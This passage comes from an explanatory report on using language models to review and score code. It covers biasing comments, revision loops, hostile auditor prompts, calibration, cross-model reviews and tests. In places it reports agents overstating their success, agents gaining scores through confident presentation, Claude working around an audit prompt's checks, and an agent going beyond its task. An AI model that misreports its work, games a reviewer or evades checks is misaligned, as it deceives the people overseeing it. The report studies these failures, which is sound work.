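Even so, the evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and changed the prompt to address them. For the design work, the engineer also added examples with detailed scores to the prompt, which kept the evaluator's scores from drifting between rounds. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

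This is one engineer's experience, and this kind of tuning fits the scores to one person's judgment, which may not suit another product. Still, it suggests that separating the reviewer from the author isn't enough to prevent scores that are too high. Separation mainly makes the reviewer easier to correct, because the engineer found it much simpler to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an author critical of its own work.

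### Comments, names and notes that change the verdict

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how far a judge's verdict depends on features that don't affect what a program does. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect solution by human contestants. They removed all the comments, then made one change at a time and asked models whether the program was correct. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the judges approved:

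| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: faulty | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 68.8% | 23.5% |
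| Variables renamed with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Extra function that nothing uses | 77.7% | 32.8% | 81.6% | 43.2% |

Adding two words at the top of a program raised GPT-4o's approval of faulty code by 12 points. A direct claim that the code was correct had much more effect than a claim of expertise. Random variable names, which make code harder to read, also raised approval. In further tests, Moon and colleagues found that even slightly longer names raised approval and that the effect grew with length.

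These changes mainly affect how strict the reviewer is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strict with the unchanged Python programs, approving 64.2% of the correct ones and 19.3% of the faulty ones. With the "correct code" comment, it approved 82.8% of the correct programs and 34.7% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, because the comment happened to offset its strictness. GPT-4o was already lenient, and the same comment lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 71.6%.

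The effects remained even when the judges wrote test cases before giving a verdict. The judges in these experiments are old models, and newer ones may be less influenced by a two-word comment.

Zhao and colleagues, who also measured how often judges repeat a verdict, tested descriptions of the code in place of changes to it. Their judges compared two solutions to the same task, one correct and one faulty. A note in the prompt described the solution in first place favourably, for instance by saying that its author wrote in a confident tone while the other was hesitant. They tested each pair in both orders, so the flattering note was attached to the correct solution half of the time and to the faulty one the other half. The results for the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, judging solutions to programming problems, were extreme:

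| Note about the first solution | Judge picks it when it is correct | Judge picks it when it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% | 92% |
| Refined version of a draft | 87% | 83% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

Without a note, this judge barely distinguished correct from faulty solutions, so its own assessment did little to offset the note. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and less affected. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 67% when the faulty solution carried the note about a confident tone. For a stronger GPT model, Zhao and colleagues report only the cases in which the note favoured the correct solution. Calling that solution refined raised accuracy from 80% to 89%, so the note did affect the model's choices, but these cases can't show how often it would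 have led the model to choose faulty code.

Length didn't have a consistent effect on scores, so writing more code doesn't reliably raise them. The judges rated a solution less favorably when a note called it long, but longer variable names raised approval in the tests by Moon and colleagues. Adding an unused function to correct Python code made GPT-4o's ratings less favorable and Gemini's more favorable.

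Some of these effects lower scores, and an out-of-date comment could make a reviewer reject sound code. But coding agents seldom describe themselves as beginners. They write tidy comments and finish with a confident report of what they fixed, and reviewers often see both with the code. The effects therefore probably raise the scores of model-written code overall. This fits Dautovi and Wu's suspicion that agents' pull requests owed part of their lead to how the agents presented them.

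In the booking service, the author agent might write in a comment above the refund function that the function handles all edge cases. The comment is evidence of what the agent intended, but the reviewer may treat it as evidence of what the function does.

### Revising until the score rises

A developer can tell the agent to keep improving the booking service until the reviewer gives it at least 8.5. In each round, the reviewer scores the code and lists its faults, the agent revises the code, and the reviewer scores the new version. The score can rise because the code is better, because it only looks better to the reviewer, or because the reviewer happened to score generously in that round.

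Luck alone can end the loop. Suppose the service's audit scores average 7.45, with a standard deviation of 0.82 as in the earlier example with correlated errors, and the agent's revisions have no effect. A single audit then has a 10% chance of reaching 8.5, and over 15 rounds the chance that at least one audit does so is 79%.

If the revisions do change the code, the rise in the score is a mixture. Suppose the agent produces ten versions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The versions differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and in the effect of their presentation on the score by the same amount, and each audit has the random variation of 0.82. If these differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that comes from better code is:

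variance in quality ÷ (variance in quality + variance in presentation + variance between audits)

With these invented figures, the share is 0.25 ÷ 1.17, or 21%. The winning version scores an average of 1.67 points above the mean of the ten. About 0.36 points of this come from better code, another 0.36 from better presentation and 0.96 from luck. A new audit of the winner would, on average, remove the luck but not the gain from presentation, because the same reviewer would respond to the same comments again.

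How much of a score increase reflects better code also depends on what the reviewer flags. If it flags a real fault, such as a bug that lets two customers book the same slot, the agent can fix it. If it flags code that was already correct, the agent may add needless code, and the next score may rise because the reviewer no longer flags the problem.

An Anthropic engineer ran a loop in which an author agent revised web page designs in response to an evaluator's criticism, with 5 to 15 rounds per design. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off. The last version was usually better overall than the early ones, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of the run. The designs also tended to become more complicated as the agent responded to criticism.

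The author agent's prompt included the evaluator's criteria, and their wording shaped the designs. A phrase comparing the best designs to museum pieces made the designs look alike. Even the first versions, made before the evaluator gave feedback, were clearly better than designs made without the criteria. So part of the benefit came from telling the author agent what good work looks like, which doesn't require scoring.

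These are one person's preferences about designs. For code, the best comparison in the studies above between judges' choices and an independent measure of quality is Raghavendra and colleagues' test. Picking the attempt with the highest overall score achieved only about half of the possible gain over picking at random. The attempts already existed, so no author had adapted its code to the judge. An agent that reads the judge's criticism and revises for several rounds has more opportunity to learn what raises its scores.

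A model that writes code can also overstate its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and the agents overstated their success when they described their work. A reviewer that reads such a description first can give the code too high a score.

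### Why the same kind of reviewer can be too strict

Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected much of the correct code they saw, and even Farrag's newer ones rejected correct programs more often than they approved faulty ones. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite. The two kinds of test differ in several ways at once:

| | Short exercises (Jin and Chen, Farrag) | Large changes (Kaddour and colleagues) |
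|---|---|---|
| Size | One short program | 107 lines in four files on average |
| Requirement | Describes everything the program should do | Describes the problem, with much left to the repository |
| Question | Does the program meet the requirement? | How likely is the patch to be correct? |
| Faulty code | About half | 65% to 78% |
| Usual mistake | Rejects correct code | Expects faulty code to pass |

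The share of faulty code affects how generous a reviewer looks. Suppose a reviewer gives every patch a 73% chance of success without reading it. That estimate is 38 points too high if 35% of the patches are correct, and 17 points too low if 90% are. The models' estimates in the study by Kaddour and colleagues hardly distinguished correct patches from faulty ones, so much of the measured overconfidence would disappear if more of the patches were correct, even if the reviewers became no better at finding faults.

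But the mix of correct and faulty programs can't account for the whole difference. On the HumanEval exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs and approved 2% of faulty ones when it gave only a verdict. If only 22% of the programs were correct, the same error rates would lead it to approve 18% of them, which is still slightly too few. The reviewers of large patches must therefore also have missed a far larger share of the faults.

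The size of the code is one likely reason its scores are too high. A reviewer can follow every line of a ten-line function, but in a change to four files, the fault may lie in how the new code works with a file the reviewer never opened. More code also gives a reviewer more to object to, so size alone should produce more false alarms as well as more missed faults. The form of the question may determine which of these errors affects the result. One supposed flaw is enough for a "no" when the question is whether a program meets its requirement, but a reviewer estimating a probability can mention the same flaw, call it minor and still answer 80%, much as Anthropic's evaluator did.

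The prompt's wording also affects overconfidence. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, asking the agents to look for bugs before they gave an estimate reduced it by up to 15 points.

Incomplete requirements probably also make the reviewer more lenient. When the reviewer has a full description, it can check the code against it, and older models even added requirements of their own. But a short problem report leaves the reviewer to work out what else the code must do, and it can easily overlook the same unstated need that the author overlooked, especially when both are the same model.

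Reviewers aren't always strict with short programs, however. In Moon and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o approved 37% of the faulty Python programs and rejected only 15% of the correct ones, although the contest problems were short and fully specified. The faulty programs were people's real wrong answers, excluding any that failed to compile, whereas many of the faults in Jin and Chen's exercises were planted and easier to see. How easy the faults are to see may therefore matter as much as the size of the program.

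No experiment described here changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The experiments also used different models, prompts and labels, and Farrag showed that faulty labels exaggerated the strictness on small programs.

The audit of the booking service meets most of the conditions associated with lenient scoring. The code is long, and the developer described it only briefly and asked for an overall score. If the developer instead gave the reviewer only the refund function and a complete list of the refund rules, the reviewer would be more likely to reject correct code. The same reviewer could therefore score the service too high, at 8, and still reject a correct function within it.

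## Telling the model to act as a hostile auditor

When a model is likely to review code too generously, a developer can use a hostile auditor prompt, which tells the model to assume the code is broken and look for proof. This usually lowers the score, but the lower score is more informative only if faulty code loses more points than sound code.

### What a hostile prompt contains

One of the more detailed published examples is *Adversarial Review*, a prompt on Charles Herring's website for checking pull requests to the cybersecurity platform WitFoo. Most of the prompt is specific to WitFoo, but the general instructions would suit any codebase.

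Under this prompt, the reviewer works in a separate session and presumes failure. Someone has just declared a pull request finished, and the reviewer's job is to "disprove that". The reviewer treats the author's description and changelog entry as claims rather than evidence. It lists every verb in them that asserts behaviour, such as "fixed" or "persists", finds the line of code that carries out that behaviour, and shows that the running program reaches that line.

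This instruction is a response to past failures. In one pull request, a function reported success without calling the component that should have done the work. In another, a fix went into a duplicate package that the running program didn't use, and the test for the fix still passed. The instruction also addresses models' tendency, measured by Moon and colleagues, to approve faulty programs more often when a comment calls the code correct.

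Each finding needs a file and line, evidence such as command output, the likely damage and a fix. The reviewer must also say whether any test would fail if someone undid the change. *Code Audit Prompt*, from Chris Lema's website, also requires a file and line range and adds "Do not pad with praise". It lets the reviewer write "No issues found" for a section, which matters because a model that must report a problem in every section may invent one.

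The WitFoo prompt has two more safeguards against invented faults. It lists patterns that look wrong but are intentional, such as a default secret key kept in the code only so the program can reject it. It also requires the reviewer to end with a list of claims it could neither confirm nor refute, and to explain why.

Neither prompt asks for a score out of 10. A developer who wants one should request it after the list of defects, since several of the weaker models in Mahmud's tests judged circuits better when they traced the behaviour before giving a verdict. A short version for the booking service could look like this:

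| Instruction | Possible wording | Mistake it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Presume failure | "Assume this service is broken and look for proof." | Approving code because it looks finished |
| Treat claims as unproved | "Comments and commit messages are claims. Find the line that makes each one true." | Trusting the author's description |
| Demand a location | "For each defect, give a file, a line and an input that fails." | Vague or invented defects |
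| Forbid praise | "Don't list strengths. If you find no defect, write that." | Letting strengths excuse a fault |
| Score last | "After the list, score each segment from 0 to 10." | Picking a number before looking |

These prompts show how people use the technique, but they aren't evidence that it works. The WitFoo prompt's author has run it dozens of times and reports that it "has never come back without hits". This could mean that every pull request had defects, or that the model reports defects whether or not they exist. To find out which, someone would have to run the prompt on code known to be sound and count the false alarms.

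### Fewer confident approvals at twice the cost

Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers greatly overestimated how many large patches would pass, repeated the reviews with a hostile prompt. Unlike the standard prompt, it told the agent that its job was to find problems such as edge cases and gaps, and required it to search for flaws before giving a probability.

To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error. It sorts the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and compares the average estimate in each band with the share of patches that passed:

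calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of patches in the band × gap between average estimate and pass rate)

A perfectly calibrated reviewer has an error of 0. All three models improved:

| Model | Overestimate, standard prompt | Overestimate, hostile prompt | Calibration error, standard prompt | Calibration error, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 0.42 | 0.30 |
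| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The share of failing patches that a reviewer rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In a batch of 100 patches, a team that merged everything rated at least 70% would accept about 32 failing patches instead of 52, which is a large improvement but still more than most teams would tolerate.

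The hostile reviews took 23.4 steps on average, up from 12.7, and the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52. The extra work may account for some of the benefit. A neutral prompt that made the agent take as many steps would help separate the effect of the wording from that of a longer search.

The prompt affected individual patches very differently. One failed patch was supposed to make an identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer judged this sufficient and put the chance of success at 85%. The hostile reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function left the field out of the results, and put the chance at 25%.

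Another patch added a missing method. The standard reviewer put its chance of success at 92%. The hostile reviewer raised some concerns but dismissed them as not affecting the main use, and gave it 85%. This patch also failed. A model told to find faults can still excuse them, as Anthropic's evaluator did before its engineer tuned it to be more sceptical.

### Lower scores or better judgement

A hostile prompt can improve calibration without making the reviewer any better at recognising faulty code. Most of the patches failed, so subtracting 12 points from every estimate, regardless of the code, would have improved calibration. If nearly all the patches had passed, the same subtraction would have made it worse.

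Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed the tests and for patches that failed:

| Model | Average fall, passing patches | Average fall, failing patches | AUROC, standard prompt | AUROC, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

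The hostile prompt lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount whether the patch was good or bad, so using it has much the same effect as raising the pass mark. A team that accepts patches rated at least 70% under the hostile prompt could make similar decisions with the standard prompt and a pass mark of about 82%, at less than half the cost.

Simple recalibration worked better still for GPT. A method called Platt scaling takes the estimates from the standard prompt and fits a curve that turns them into realistic probabilities:

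corrected estimate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × original estimate + b))

The number a sets how strongly the corrected estimate depends on the original one, and b moves all the estimates up or down. Both are calculated from patches whose outcomes are already known. The correction reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the hostile prompt.

But the curve normally leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it can't improve GPT's weak discrimination. A well-calibrated version would rate nearly every patch at about 35%, which is right on average but doesn't help in deciding which patches to merge.

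The hostile prompt lowered the estimates for failing patches more than those for passing patches, by 13 points for Gemini and 8 for Claude. Better judgement would produce this pattern. However, if the prompt lowered both groups' estimates equally, chance would still produce differences this large about 18 times in 100 for Gemini and 9 times in 100 for Claude. Only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's passed, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect or exaggerate a small one.

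Even if the gain is real, Claude is still a weak reviewer. At an AUROC of 0.64, it would rank a failing patch above a passing one in more than a third of pairs. Its estimates before any code existed had the same AUROC, so the hostile review of a finished patch separated successes from failures no better than a forecast from the task description and the repository.

### The risk of invented faults

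Kaddour and colleagues scored the agents' probabilities but not the defects they listed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often hostile reviewers invent faults. Prompts that were more demanding but not hostile did raise false alarms, both when Jin and Chen, and also Farrag, asked for an explanation and a fix, and when Song asked for a second round.

False alarms can waste the time of the people who check them. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Refute-or-Promote* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed their reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers investigate more than 19 unfounded reports for every real one.

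A strict tone seems to matter less when the reviewer can compare the work with a known answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models mark answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions against a reference. When they gave the best judges six roles, including a strict one and a lenient one, accuracy varied by at most 0.55 percentage points. A reviewer of new code usually has no reference solution, so an instruction to be suspicious probably affects its verdict more.

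### A flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

Agarwal had hostile agents attack the findings instead of the code. Over 31 days, language-model agents searched seven targets, including encryption libraries and compilers, for defects. Other agents then tried to refute each suspected defect while at least one agent argued that it was real. The refuters saw the claim but not the argument for it, so that it couldn't sway them. A suspected defect survived the first stage only if its advocate made a plausible case and no refuter could point to code that contradicted it.

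This process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected security flaws. Four of the survivors received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

In an early campaign, before Agarwal made practical tests compulsory, more than 80 agents, including adversarial reviewers, worked on OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. They endorsed a flaw that supposedly leaked information through the software's responses to different kinds of invalid message. Ten agents assigned to check the flaw, one of them a stronger model acting as arbiter, all confirmed it. A separate session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed if the flaw existed were identical, so the flaw was not real.

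All the agents had made the same false assumption about what the software does after one of its checks succeeds. Ten reviewers who each confirm a false alarm 30% of the time would all confirm it about six times in a million if their mistakes were independent. When the reviewers share an assumption, ten confirmations provide almost no more evidence than one.

Before any code existed, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Under the hostile prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. The hostile reviewers could also see the finished patches, which may explain some of the improvement.

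Refuters can also dismiss a real flaw. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a suspected defect in the colour-management library lcms2 because only an impractically large file seemed able to trigger it. Another agent, told to look for ways the defect could matter, found that a small file was enough. The defect now has an entry in the vulnerability catalogue, but it would have stayed rejected if a person had not overruled the agents.

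Whether a hostile auditor raises or lowers the code's score depends on what it attacks. Attacking the code turns up more faults and lowers the score, while attacking the findings removes some of them and raises it. Agarwal's hostile agents lowered the severity rating in eight of nine cases. A developer who runs the first kind of auditor and then the second could remove some false alarms but also lose real findings.

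The campaigns can't show how often either mistake happens. One expert in the field directed them and changed the method along the way. Agarwal didn't test the parts of the method separately or measure how many real flaws it missed.

### A critic that checks the reviewer

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), which is unrelated to the WitFoo prompt of the same name, tested a smaller arrangement. An author agent writes code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic decides whether each reported problem is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and the author revises the code only after they finish.

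They compared this arrangement with simpler ones, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The first test had 105 programming problems, 57 of them hard. The second used the 100 pull requests from Kumar's benchmark and measured how well the review comments matched those of human reviewers:

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Hard problems solved | F1 on pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 of 57 | not applicable |
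| One reviewer | 77% | 36 of 57 | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 of 57 | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 of 57 | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic with an evidence rule | not tested | not tested | 0.533 |

On the programming problems, adding a second independent reviewer didn't help, but adding a critic led to about ten more solved problems than using one reviewer alone. Some of this gain may come from extra revision. The author revised its code once with one or two reviewers, but with a critic, the code was reviewed again after each revision until the reviewer and critic immediately agreed that it had no flaws.

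On the pull requests, the same arrangement did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, meaning that the two agents agreed without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative bug, and the judge classed three of the five comments as fabricated. In another case, the critic raised a real problem that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer confidently rejected it without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the review omitted the problem.

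The evidence rule prevents either agent from winning a dispute by sounding certain. The critic can agree with a finding, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or express a doubt that it can't yet support. If the critic cites contradicting code, the reviewer has to revise or drop the finding. If the critic only expresses a doubt, the reviewer has to cite code that confirms or refutes the finding, and keep or drop it accordingly.

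With this rule, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the arrangements. That is only 0.03 higher than with two independent reviewers, and Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark they then used to test it. Testing it on new pull requests would give a fairer estimate.

In a third test, on 500 problem reports from Python projects, Claude Code solved 71.6% without review. With the original reviewer and critic, it solved 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. For one bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, the reviewer's first idea fixed only the symptom, and the critic directed the author to the function that caused it.

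The same process ruined a patch for the astronomy library Astropy. The task was to add one option for writing tables. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The author then changed how the library reads tables, and the patch failed its tests. Without any review, the agent had solved the task with a shorter patch.

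### Comparing a hostile score with a neutral one

Suppose the booking service scores 7.45 in a neutral audit. The developer repairs several faults, switches to a hostile prompt and gets 6.4. The code may well have improved despite the lower score, because the same number reflects a different standard under each prompt.

Changing the prompt can change how strict a judge is without making it less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to difficult questions against verified answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on the prompt, but detailed prompts cut the share of errors that were wrong approvals by 28.9 percentage points. The study didn't test hostile prompts or code review, but it shows that equally accurate judges can make different kinds of errors.

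The safest comparison uses the same model and exactly the same prompt wording for both versions of the code, with several runs of each to average out the noise. The WitFoo prompt keeps getting longer, with new checks added as Claude finds ways around the old ones. This is sensible for catching faults, but a rise in findings from one month to the next may come from the longer prompt.

Tools can make it easier to notice when the review standard changes. *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) describes an OpenAI plugin that lets Claude Code users run reviews with Codex. The plugin has one command for ordinary review and another for adversarial review, which questions design decisions and tests assumptions. A developer who records which command produced each result can avoid accidentally comparing results from the two.

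Adding a fixed number of points to a hostile score corrects it only if the hostile prompt lowers every score by the same amount, as it nearly did for GPT in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Gemini's estimates fell by 15 points on average, but by 5 for passing patches and 18 for failing ones. Adding 15 points back would leave the average passing patch 10 points above its neutral estimate and the average failing patch 3 points below. The developer can't choose the right correction without already knowing whether the patch works.

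Hostile and neutral scores can be compared once each is converted separately to an actual success rate. If 70% of the programs that scored 6 under the hostile prompt were correct, and so were 70% of those that scored 8 under the neutral prompt, then a hostile 6 means the same as a neutral 8 for similar code. Without such figures, the developer can run both prompts on the same version of the booking service and compare the scores. If payment scores 9 under the neutral prompt but 5 under the hostile one, the hostile report should include the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, which the developer can then try.

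## Checking the scores with tests, other models and labelled samples

An input that makes the program fail is better evidence than either score, because anyone can run the program on it and see the failure. A developer can also give the reviewer test results before it scores the code.

### What test results add to a review

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' own tests, most often because the patch left something out. In one case, Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a certain search option. The patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1.

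Six smaller or older models reviewed the attempts. They first worked from an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, whose claims nobody had checked. They then reviewed the same attempts with the results of the official tests. Guo and colleagues used 32 attempts to choose how to present the results, and report the other 122:

| Reviewer model | Faulty rejected, summary | Correct rejected, summary | Faulty rejected, test results | Correct rejected, test results |
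|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six models improved on both measures. However, the same tests supplied the reference labels, so a reviewer could score perfectly by repeating the test results. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these figures as an upper limit. On a further set of patches, the false rejections they examined came from models that claimed the tests had failed when the evidence showed a pass. The researchers recommend acting on a clear test result automatically, without asking a small model to interpret it.

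Telling a reviewer only that the tests passed may help much less. Zhan and colleagues (2026), whose study Farrag summarises, told two judge models that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their judgements. The two findings are compatible because official results separate good patches from bad ones, whereas a bare statement that all tests passed gives the reviewer no failing case to examine and doesn't show what the tests cover. Farrag's own reviewers, who saw the results of a few printed examples, also changed their verdicts very little.

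### When nobody has written the decisive test

A developer who asks for a review usually has no official tests for the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues therefore built a procedure that works without them:

1. Reject the patch if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if an automatic check finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and discard the test unless it fails on the old code. Accept the patch if it passes this test and reject it if it fails.
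4. Send everything else to Llama 3.1 8B, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

The procedure caught 76% of faulty patches but rejected 66% of correct ones. Of the 21 false rejections, 19 came from the last step, where the reviewer had no decisive test result.

The generated tests were also weak evidence. Rejecting a patch that failed one was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch that passed was right only 30% of the time. About 30% of all patches that changed any code were correct, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. These percentages come from only about 20 patches, but a plausible reason for the weakness is that some generated tests were too strict and others checked too little.

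The rule that a test must first fail on the old code is useful for repairs. If the booking service lets two customers take the same slot, a good test fails because of the double booking before the repair and passes afterwards. The rule doesn't help with a service built from scratch, because every test fails on an empty repository.

### Changes that pass the tests but would not be merged

Even good tests cover only part of what a reviewer should judge. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with software maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each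 change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusts for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

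Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. A test suite could in principle catch these functional failures, but it can't do much about style and conventions. Passing tests therefore supports a high score for correctness in the booking service's audit, but not for maintainability or architecture.

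METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The human changes averaged only about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about a 6,000-line application.

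Tests written to check one specific change can also fail valid solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

### A second opinion from a different model

Where tests are missing, a developer can ask another model for a review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused 30 pieces of Claude's work, containing 150 planted errors, from the earlier experiments on fresh-context review. Three models from other companies reviewed them: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including the earlier reviews, there were 900 sessions in ten conditions.

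A single review by another model was not clearly better than one by Claude in a fresh context. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.3% and Claude 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 24.0%. On the ten programs alone, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 37.2%.

The case for a second model is stronger when the developer pays for two reviews and keeps the findings of both:

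| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 pieces as the row above | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of its advantage may come from adding a better reviewer, whichever company made it. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, while the GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair found 64. The mixed pair in the table is also the best of the combinations that Song could have formed from the stored runs. Those combinations found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors. GPT-5.4 also worked through a coding agent that could read files in its folder. Song has no record of which folder it was, so the answer files may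 have been in it, although GPT-5.4's findings never mention them.

Capability also mattered in an experiment where the reviewer rewrote the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution, and the reviewer then returned either the same program or a corrected one, without running anything. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

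| Author model | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT's programs and broke 5, while GPT repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. GPT also improved its own programs considerably, so a review can help even when the same model does it. The cheapest good option was to have Claude write the program without a review, at $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 when GPT wrote and Claude reviewed. These results concern edits, not scores, but they show that acting on a weaker reviewer's objections without checking them can break working code.

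### What shared errors take away

Different models also miss some of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have about 54 in common (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but they had 65.

From Song's counts, the correlation between the two reviewers' results is about 0.31. When a developer averages the verdicts of n equally good reviewers, and any two of them have errors with the correlation ρ, the average is as informative as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

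effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.31 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Adding reviewers never raises the effective number above 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 3 for a correlation of 0.31. That correlation comes from one pair of models and 30 pieces of work, so it is only a rough guide. It arises partly because some planted errors are hard for any reviewer to see.

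Reviews by two different models overlapped less than two reviews by the same model. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. The average overlap was 52% for two Claude reviews, 59% for two GPT-5.4 reviews, and 46% for one of each. A second model therefore adds some independence, but not much.

A larger study, on tasks other than coding, suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. Song reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It is unknown whether this holds for code review, but it matters because a careful developer would choose strong models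 from different companies.

### Whether groups of agents can replace human reviewers

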